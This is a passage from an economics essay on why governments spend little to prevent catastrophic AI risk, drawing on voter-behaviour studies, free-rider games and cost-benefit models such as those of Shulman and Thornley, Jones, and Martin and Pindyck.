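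Posner summarized his reasons in a Project Syndicate column a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If such a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills 2,500 a year on average, and warning systems would cost far less than the losses they prevent. But a politician who serves eight years has only about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of being in office when it strikes, so she will probably never have to answer for doing nothing. Posner also argues that officials have so many dangers to consider that they ignore any below a high threshold of attention. Even an official who understood probabilities perfectly might do this because of the workload.

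He adds that people tend to dismiss low probabilities, which weakens political support for precautions. On this view, disbelief and bad incentives reinforce each other, and a small budget can result from both.

The argument about short careers is weaker for AI if AGI is near. A minister who shares the LEAP experts' low estimate for the years to 2030 can still expect to leave office before AGI arrives, but one who agrees with the AI safety leaders, who gave even odds of AGI by 2033, cannot count on that.

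Interviews with 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology support the point about attention (Nathan and Hyams, 2021, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*). The interviewees included civil servants from Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Most thought existing arrangements were inadequate. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have little time for anything but the next task. Nathan and Hyams conclude that politicians sometimes neglect catastrophic risks almost by accident, because their time and attention are already overstretched.

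One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. By the interviewee's account, the member neither understood the issue nor cared about it, so the budget grew without any change in the member's estimate of the danger. This is a single anecdote, and the researchers don't claim that their interviews represent policymakers in general, because they found participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

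### Harm that nobody can sue over

People often learn to manage shared resources after they suffer from misusing them. A village that overfishes its lake sees the catch shrink and can agree on limits. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies can't learn this way about catastrophes that are very rare or would happen only once. He gives three causes of neglect. Two are psychological: people can't recall an example of the disaster, and they respond weakly to huge numbers of deaths. He calls the third "underdeterrence", meaning that the usual penalties for causing harm don't work.

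Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, and a company that had to pay for all of it would spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a court can't take more than the company has. Its expected loss from lawsuits is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the threat of being sued gives it reason to spend only a twentieth as much on precautions. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

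If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the company responsible or vote out the government. The people in charge have some reason to be careful because they would die too, but each of them may weigh only their own life against what they hope to gain.

Underdeterrence explains why companies take weak precautions better than it explains why public budgets are small. If anything, it is a reason for governments to spend more, because they have to prevent disasters that courts couldn't punish afterwards. Liability could still deter smaller accidents, since one that killed 50 people would leave many others able to sue. Some of the precautions against such accidents would also reduce the larger danger.

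Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers. Opinion on AI fits this only partly. LEAP's experts gave a smaller AI disaster by 2050 a higher probability than the public did, but more than a quarter of American voters say extinction is likely.

### What voters reward

Politicians who expect to be in office when a disaster strikes may still gain nothing by preparing for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this with data on natural disasters in the United States. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. The paper compared this spending, county by county, with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

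They modeled the share of the vote that the president's party won in county c in election t as

Voteₜ = county effect + year effect + β₁ Damage + β₂ Relief + β₃ Preparedness + β₄ Voteₜ₋₁

plus an error term. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes anything that moved the whole country, such as a recession. The spending terms are the logarithm of one plus dollars per person over the three years before the election. The estimate of β₂ was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

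Voters ignored spending on disaster preparedness, although it reduced damage. Spending 1% more over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Protection such as a flood wall lasts for more than one term, so the estimate of all future savings is higher, at about $15 per dollar after allowing for wear and for the interest the money could have earned.

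The statistical margin of error alone means that figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project might be less useful. But even the low end would make preparedness a good investment, so uncertainty about the exact return is not a good reason to neglect it.

Voters rewarded disaster relief only when it reached individuals directly, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not when it funded debris removal. They also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so their response can't be explained only by benefits arriving under a later president. An AI testing institute resembles the unrewarded programs because it makes no direct payments to individuals and succeeds when disasters don't happen.

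Later surveys suggest that voters favor preparedness more than their votes imply. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness, while the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. In an experiment with 2,618 people, those given no additional information allocated an average of $44 million to preparedness. Those who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated about $5 million more. People who had lived through disasters gave no more to preparedness than others did.

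*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) likewise reports strong support for prevention, and for candidates who pursue it, even among the groups most opposed. One of its co-authors said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports that the public is as interested in preparedness as in relief, and that legislators fail to use that support.

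Both sets of results can be right. Survey respondents are told about preparedness and asked to consider it, while voters may not know what their county received. Similarly, most Americans want the government to regulate AI more, but few rank it among their leading issues. Politicians could try to close this gap by making prevention visible. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that from 1996 to 2000, the president's party did about 1.9% better in participating counties than elsewhere, but they caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

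Voters may also give politicians less credit for prevention because they doubt it works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between invented candidates with different records. They gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparedness. But when they learned that a candidate's preparations had reduced the damage, they valued this about as much as effective relief. They apparently gave attempts at preparedness less credit because they expected them to fail, rather than because they thought preparedness was unnecessary.

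Distrust can also keep governments from funding prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who know that politicians spend too little on prevention and re-elect them anyway. These voters can't tell honest politicians from corrupt ones who would profit from prevention contracts, so they treat such spending as a sign of corruption. Voters who suspect that AI companies would capture a safety budget might react similarly.

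### Waiting for someone else to pay

An AI catastrophe could harm every country, so much of the benefit of preventing one would go to countries that didn't pay for it. Suppose two equal countries agree that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $8 trillion. Each can spend $10 billion on a safety program that reduces the risk to both by a tenth, and two programs would reduce it by a fifth. Each program is therefore worth 0.1 × 1% × $8 trillion, or $8 billion, to each country. The table shows their net gains in billions of dollars, with country A's first.

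| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **A doesn't pay** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is $2 billion better off not paying, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If each follows its own interest, neither pays, although each would gain $6 billion if both paid.

The countries' estimate of the risk still matters. If they thought a catastrophe more than 1.25% likely, the program would be worth over $10 billion to each of them, and either would pay for it alone. Below 0.625%, it wouldn't be worth its cost even to both combined. Free-riding blocks a worthwhile program only when their estimate falls between those figures. With 20 such countries, the lower figure drops to about 0.06%, so free-riding blocks the program over a much wider range. A higher perceived likelihood can overcome free-riding, and so this explanation isn't fully separate from the common one.

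Free-riding also can't explain why Britain spends about eight times as much on its testing institute as the United States does. If it did, the United States would be readier to act alone because its larger economy has more to lose, and Britain would wait, as Posner expects small countries to do.

Cooperation is easier when everyone knows how much effort will prevent the disaster. Suppose that two countries will each lose $16 billion unless they spend $10 billion between them. If each expects the other to pay half, it does better to pay its own $5 billion than to hold back and lose $16 billion. Now suppose that the necessary total could be anything from zero to $20 billion, with every amount equally likely. Each extra $1 billion then lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth only $0.8 billion to the country that spends it. As in the table, each country does better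 by not spending, even though both would be better off if both spent enough to prevent the disaster.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in experiments on climate cooperation, published in 2012 and 2014. Groups of ten students played for real money and could make non-binding pledges before contributing to a common fund. When they knew that 150 contributions would avert a large loss, most groups contributed enough. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, contributions fell far short and the loss was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had much less effect. In the later experiment, groups often avoided the loss when the range for the threshold was narrow enough.

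Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is slightly different, because the date doesn't determine how much prevention is enough. If governments knew that a particular program would make AGI safe, they could agree to pay for it without knowing whether AGI was coming in 2033 or 2060. But the date does affect how fast they must work. If safe AGI required 20,000 person-years of research, finishing by 2033 would take about 2,900 people working from 2026, and finishing by 2060 would take about 600. The roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025 would be more than enough to finish by 2060 but too few to finish by 2033. Governments that disagreed about the date would then also disagree about how much each country should contribute now.

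Nobody knows whether the real requirement is near 20,000 person-years, and this uncertainty is closer to the kind Barrett and Dannenberg studied. More precise forecasts of AGI would therefore remove only part of the obstacle. Governments also have tools the students lacked, such as binding treaties and trade penalties.

### Rivalry over AI

Countries that share a lake want their neighbors to protect it, and they don't fear losing it by fishing less. With AI, a government may believe that caution would give military power or a valuable industry to a rival. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but the plan also called for the government to evaluate the national security risks of advanced models. White House officials evidently saw dangers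 in AI but thought losing to China would be worse.

Companies face the same pressure. A company that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and a government that requires the delay may drive the company abroad. A director of a non-governmental organization told Nathan and Hyams that safeguards in one country might encourage businesses to move to another. Another interviewee, a health security expert, said leaders' first obligation in a crisis is to their own citizens, whatever international agreements they have signed.

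Governments also expect AI to benefit their economies. Britain's plan for expanding its use, published in January 2025, cited an estimate that AI could add an average of £47 billion a year to the economy over a decade. A minister who believes this has a reason to avoid anything that might discourage investment, even if she also believes the risk is real.

Rivalry explains resistance to pauses and strict rules better than it explains small research budgets. A government worried only about speed could still pay generously for research that delays nothing. Spending another £60 million on testing would hardly slow Britain down, and knowing how a model might fail could help a country use it. Rivalry is a better explanation when testing can delay a product, as David Sacks warned it might.

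### A place on the register

Official risk assessments show that governments can recognize a danger without funding its prevention. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register listed AI among its chronic risks, which are long-term problems it describes separately from sudden emergencies. The register gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest level of impact, but it gave AI no likelihood or impact score. In the United States, a December 2022 law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks. RAND published the resulting assessment in 2024, and it covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions.

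Listing a risk in a register doesn't mean that ministers accept a particular probability, and it doesn't give any department money, which someone still has to request. An official told Nathan and Hyams that when a health ministry requests money for preparedness, the treasury asks what "preparedness" means and what return the investment will bring. There is no standard answer. The request is harder to make for AI, because a health ministry can at least count hospital beds and vaccine doses.

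Alarming language can make it harder to raise catastrophic risks with senior leaders. One interviewee thought the term "global catastrophic risk" scared them and suggested calling the subject "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within a few years he could mention existential risk to a general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, and the subject has since become much more respectable.

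### Reasonable doubts about the remedies

The treasury's question about returns is fair, because an official may accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and still think that another £100 million would not change it. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability without removing it. Even Jay Obernolte, who wanted a larger budget for the American center, was unsure how much it needed. Money spent too quickly can also go to people who relabel their existing work as safety research. Wiener, who favors precaution against catastrophes, warns that careless precautions may create new dangers.

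Catastrophic AI risk competes for funding with harms that AI already causes. Fraud and fake images have victims who can describe their losses, and more researchers express substantial concern about false information than about catastrophe. Governments can also spend the money on vaccines, which will save a fairly predictable number of lives. A health minister who compares vaccines with research whose effect is unknown, and chooses the vaccines, isn't neglecting the risk.

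However, governments also underfund prevention that is known to work. In the American data, spending on disaster preparedness as a whole returned several times its cost, but presidents had little electoral reason to provide it. Uncertainty about whether remedies work therefore can't fully explain why prevention budgets are generally small, though it may matter a good deal for AI.

Internal budget papers would help to show whether a government didn't fund precautions because it had reasonable doubts about them or because it neglected the risk. If treasury officials rejected a proposal because its benefits were too small or uncertain, the papers should contain an estimate, or at least a comparison with other uses of the money. If nobody drew up a proposal, neglect is more likely. A government unsure which precautions work should also pay for studies to find out, because these cost little compared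 with the programs they would guide. If it funds neither the precautions nor the studies, it can't easily blame uncertainty about remedies.

The timing of spending increases can also suggest why governments had not spent more earlier. Spending should rise soon after researchers demonstrate a remedy if officials were waiting for one, and after a frightening event if they had not been paying attention. Britain's extra £120 million in October 2026 followed a series of security incidents, which better fits inattention. But incidents also reveal which defenses failed, so they can give officials who were waiting for a remedy a better idea of what to buy.

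Researchers could test these explanations in an experiment with budget officials. They could randomly assign officials to receive a higher estimate of the risk, strong evidence that a particular precaution works, or a promise that other countries will match their spending. Each official would then divide a fixed sum among AI safety, present harms from AI and other programs. If only the higher estimate increased the money for safety, that would support the common explanation that officials spend little because they think the risk is low. If officials ignored the estimate but responded to the evidence or the promise, that would suggest that doubts about remedies or about other countries matter more.

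## How much spending a given probability would justify

Whether $10 million a year is too little for the American testing center depends on what the money could achieve. Since the 1980s, American presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, including rules that prevent deaths. The same method gives a rough idea of how much an official who accepts a given probability of an AI catastrophe should be willing to spend.

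### What a small reduction in risk is worth

To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the value of preventing one expected death, inferred from how people trade money against risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,200 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $12 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value is $12 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that three federal departments and agencies used figures of about $12 million in 2021. The Department of Transportation gave a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

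If N people would die in a catastrophe, V is the value of a statistical life and Δp is the reduction in the catastrophe's probability, the benefit of a precaution is

B = N × V × Δp

For a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans, N × V is $4,080 trillion. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth about $4.1 trillion. A program that costs C breaks even when

Δp = C / (N × V)

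which for $1 billion is about 1 in 4 million. That is the equivalent of preventing 83 deaths.

| Reduction in the chance that all Americans die | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $40.8 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $4.1 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $4.1 billion |
| 1 in 4.1 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 408 million | $10 million |

For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population, the values are a tenth as large.

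The most uncertain input is Δp, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that a given sum of money buys. The population is known, and plausible values of a life differ by a factor of two or three. But nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers that probability, and two informed people could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The probability of the catastrophe limits how much a program can achieve, even though it isn't in the formula. If a program removes a fraction r of a risk p, then Δp = r × p. The LEAP experts' 5% chance by 2100 of losing a tenth of humanity is equivalent to about 0.07% a year. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, that would be about 24,000 expected American deaths a year, valued at about $286 billion. The testing center would justify its $10 million if it removed 1 part in 29,000 of that risk.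 If an official thought the risk was a thousand times smaller, the center would have to remove about 3.5% of it to break even, and the official might reasonably doubt that it could. Doubt about the risk can therefore justify a small budget, but it has to be extreme unless the official also doubts that the money would do any good.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of precautions against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Because fewer than 9 billion people are alive, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in one, so the package would save about 181,500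 American lives on average.

They then make assumptions that count against the package. They value each life at only $7 million, and assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. They also discount the benefit by 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance uses. The benefit is then

181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is about $517 billion even if it includes only the years of life gained by Americans already alive. Under assumptions the paper describes as more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

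The items they list in the package add up to about $320 billion. More than 90% of that is for defenses against biological threats, and at most $10 billion is for work on AI safety and governance. The package's benefits could easily exceed its costs even if the AI part achieved nothing, so its overall benefit-cost ratio isn't evidence for AI spending. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

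The 0.1-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of it. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This clarifies the claim but gives no reason to believe it. They have a better argument for the pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that severe have come about once a century, so this argument doesn't rely on forecasts of something that has never happened.

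### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much it is best to spend on AI risk. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would be 5–10% of income a year. The figure would be lower if spending can't remove the whole risk.

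His model includes this limit. If δ₀ is the chance of extinction without any precautions and a country spends S years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining chance is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^S]

Here φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending a full year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He assumes that the danger comes once, after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations.

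With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was zero in about a third of them, usually because the risk was small and hard to reduce, and at least 1% in 65% of them.

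These percentages appear too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, but Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 years' GDP. The table shows the same comparison for several of his other cases. The first column of figures is his, and the other two follow from his assumptions.

| Case | Share of GDP each year | Total cost, in years of GDP | Value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP |
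|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

In every row, the spending costs more than it could be worth. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost also covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents of benefit. If the risk is 5% instead of 1%, with everything else unchanged, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

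Jones still concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. That conclusion is doubtful if the risk is 1%, but even the corrected model supports very large spending if the risk is as high as many AI researchers think.

Both results depend on the assumption about what money can achieve. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so on Jones's curve the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 8 million. The field has roughly 1,100 full-time workers, so the best unfunded projects might do much better. If they were ten times as effective, the first dollars would return about four times their cost even with a 1% risk. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number.

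### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake for a government to pay for precautions against AI, pandemics and nuclear war all together, even if each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. This can happen when the precautions are very expensive.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% at the future date. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor.

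| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Considered separately, each precaution is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test. But paying for one leaves people poorer, and the second is then worth only 33% of what they have left, so they do best to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

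Martin and Pindyck also work through seven real dangers, not including AI, using figures they describe as speculative and largely illustrative. The values of preventing each danger separately add up to about 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven together is worth only 34%. With moderate aversion to risk, it is best to prevent all but climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, climate catastrophe is worth preventing, but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes are not.

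This matters for proposals as large as Jones's, which would take a noticeable share of everyone's income, but hardly for a program of $3 billion a year, which is about 0.01% of American GDP and too little to affect people's other choices. A government can therefore judge most realistic AI safety budgets separately, as long as the small programs it approves don't add up to a large one.

Precautions against the same danger can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Safer laboratories alone would halve it, and so would a system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. Whichever comes first would remove half a percentage point, and the other would then remove only a quarter of a point. The first few AI safety programs are probably also worth more than later ones, so a high return on today's small budget doesn't mean a budget a hundred times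 larger would earn the same return.

### Fat tails

The calculations so far multiply a single loss by a single probability. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this can miss most of the danger when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes are. He used climate change as his example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). He estimated about a 5% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it warms by more than 20°C. He based these figures, which he called "wildly uncertain", on 22 published studies and a rough allowance for methane and other gases that warming might release.

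A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The policy implications depend on whether it shrinks quickly enough to offset the growing losses. If disasters ten times as costly are always 20 times less likely, each step up in severity adds half as much expected loss as the one before, and an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme cases. If disasters ten times as costly are only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total depends almost entirely on the most severe disaster the analyst includes.

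Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have little experience to learn from, because limited data can't rule out extreme values. Economists also usually assume that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these ideas imply that society should give up almost everything to be slightly safer, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". He avoided this conclusion by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilization, similar to the value of a statistical life. The right policy then depends heavily on that unknown value.

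William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be very fat, and people must be willing to pay without limit to avoid even a negligible chance of losing everything. In practice they aren't, since they tolerate small risks from asteroids. Nordhaus also pointed out that if governments see the climate warming faster than expected and cut emissions in time, the worst outcomes become much less likely.

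Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities on which much of the debate had centered. This was a sensible retreat, because leaving out the worst cases can produce the wrong answer even if the expected loss is finite.

For AI, the simple formula already has a limit like Weitzman's, because the loss can't exceed the value of everyone alive unless the formula counts people who haven't been born. Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring for AI than for the climate, because warming takes decades, whereas some researchers think AI could go from speeding up research to replacing researchers within a few years. Governments could still learn from smaller accidents along the way.

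### How the date of AGI changes the answer

Agencies value a future benefit less than a present one, partly because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere. A benefit of $1 million in 20 years is worth about $554,000 today at a discount rate of 3% and $258,000 at 7%. A distant AGI date therefore lowers the present value of preventing a catastrophe, but it also gives research longer to produce results. Whether an earlier date makes a program more valuable depends on how quickly the program works.

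Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years.

| AGI arrives | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 25% | 0% |
| In 20 years | 25% | 50% |
| In 40 years | 50% | 50% |

Both think AGI, whenever it arrives, has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A government is considering two programs that would each remove 1% of that danger. A system of security checks would work almost immediately, while a research program would produce nothing for its first ten years. With a 3% discount rate, 340 million people and $12 million per life, the programs' present values are as follows.

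| Program | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Security checks | $2.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Slow research | $1.2 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The second forecaster values the programs equally because she thinks neither AGI nor the danger can arrive before the research is finished. The first forecaster thinks the security checks are worth 70% more than the research. A newspaper that reported only their shared median would leave out the disagreement that matters to the budget.

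In reality, research might help a little even if AGI arrived before it was finished, and security checks might become useless as systems improve. A higher discount rate gives even more weight to the early years. At 7%, the first forecaster values the security checks about 70% more than the second does, compared with 18% more at 3%.

A later date also gives a government time to find out what works. Suppose there are two approaches to controlling advanced AI, only one will succeed, and researchers expect to know which in five years. The second forecaster could wait and then fund the right one. If the first forecaster waits, she has a 25% chance of having nothing ready when AGI arrives, so she might prefer to fund both now. But waiting only helps if someone funds the early research that will settle the question, so a distant date is a better reason to delay a large program than to spend nothing.

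Jones's results also suggest spending more each year if the danger is nearer, with 16.9% of GDP when it is five years away and 10.2% when it is 20 years away. The exact percentages are doubtful, but it makes sense to spend more each year when there are fewer years in which to spend. His model assumes that money works equally well however quickly a country spends it. In practice, research can't expand as quickly as spending can, because new researchers take years to train.

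Economists disagree about whether to discount future lives. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a discount rate of zero in its main calculation, on the grounds that people in every generation count equally. The choice of rate makes a large difference for benefits centuries away, but much less for AI if AGI is likely within a few decades. Even at a 3% annual rate, a life saved in 20 years counts for more than half as much as one saved today.

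### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate risks from records of millions of past accidents, and astronomers can use the laws of physics, but people who forecast an AI catastrophe have only their judgment. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of rare events, because someone who gives such events a 1% chance and someone who gives them a 0.01% chance will both look right almost every time. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should give people reasons they can check when it restricts their freedom.

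Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates often need only exceed a low threshold to justify spending. A $1 billion program that removed 1% of the danger would break even if the chance of everyone dying were 1 in 41,000. There is no need to settle whether the true chance is 0.1% or 10%, because the program would be worth funding either way.

This is a good answer for cheap programs but not for costly ones. A restriction on AI development that cost the economy $1 trillion and removed 1% of the danger would need a risk of about 2.5% to break even. It would be justified at ESPAI's median of 10%, if permanent disempowerment is as bad as death. It would not be justified at the LEAP experts' 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, which has the same expected deaths as a 0.5% chance of losing everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against costly policies, which are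 the ones that concern them most.

The reply also assumes that the program removes 1% of the danger, and no one can check that number either. A program that removed only a millionth of the danger would break even only if the chance of everyone dying were about 25%. More accurate estimates of that chance can't determine how much spending is justified while estimates of what the money achieves vary this much.

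### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Another objection is that the formula would justify spending on any sufficiently terrible danger, even a very unlikely one. Under the formula, removing a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies is worth $4.1 billion. An imaginative official could list a thousand such dangers, and protection against all of them would be worth $4.1 trillion, more than half of what the American government spends in a year.

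Shulman and Thornley think governments should not include everyone who might ever live in the calculation, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject them. They would count future generations only to the extent citizens are willing to pay to protect them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges where survivors could rebuild.

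Counting only living people limits the problem but doesn't remove it. A government still needs some evidence that each danger is real and that a precaution would reduce it, and most of the thousand imagined dangers would fail that test. The risk from AI has more support, since thousands of researchers have put it at several percent. But the decision to spend $1 billion depends on reducing that risk by about 1 in 4 million, which is too small a change for anyone to detect. Road safety programs also reduce each driver's risk only slightly, but officials can count road deaths afterwards to find out whether the programs worked.

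### Money that is wasted or does harm

Waste alone is easy to include in the calculation. If half of a $1 billion program achieves nothing, the other half must achieve twice as much for the program to break even. But a program that only breaks even at $12 million per life is still a worse use of money than vaccines that prevent a death for $1 million.

Spending that increases the danger is a more serious problem. Some safety research also makes AI easier to sell, which could bring powerful AI sooner. Suppose a $1 billion program has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in a million and a 40% chance of having no effect. Its expected benefit is about $2.4 billion, which is more than it costs. If the program instead has a 40% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to about $0.8 billion, which is less than it costs.

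Governments can reduce this problem by choosing projects that do little to improve AI's abilities, such as plans for responding to accidents. Faster progress also might not be harmful. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth could be better if it shortened a dangerous period. A larger budget wouldn't make up for misjudging whether faster progress helps or harms.

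### A value based on small risks

The $4,080 trillion value for all American lives is about 140 times the country's yearly GDP, so Americans could never pay it. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, warn that applying the value of a statistical life to a whole population can produce totals like this. That value is based on what people would pay for a small change in their chance of survival, not what they would pay to avoid certain death. They cite a study that estimated the value of a statistical life at about $8.4 million, but the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death at only $447,000. The second figure is lower partly because people can't pay more than they have.

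The higher value is still reasonable for most AI safety programs, because they would change each person's chance of dying by a tiny amount. Martin and Pindyck give the same reason for using it for pandemics. Even at $447,000 per life, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $152 billion to Americans, and spending $1 billion would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 152,000.

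Shulman and Thornley's package is more sensitive to the choice. When they value each year of life at $100,000 instead of using the value of a statistical life, their cautious estimate of the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the $400 billion cost. At $50,000 a year, a figure that American medical researchers often cite, the whole package would fail a cost-benefit test on the same assumptions, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass.

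Extinction also differs from the deaths in the studies behind these values. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects her family to outlive her and inherit what she owns. Martin and Pindyck's model assumes that a dead person's wealth still benefits someone. If everyone died, nobody would inherit anything, so figures based on such choices leave out whatever people would pay for their children, and everyone else, to outlive them.
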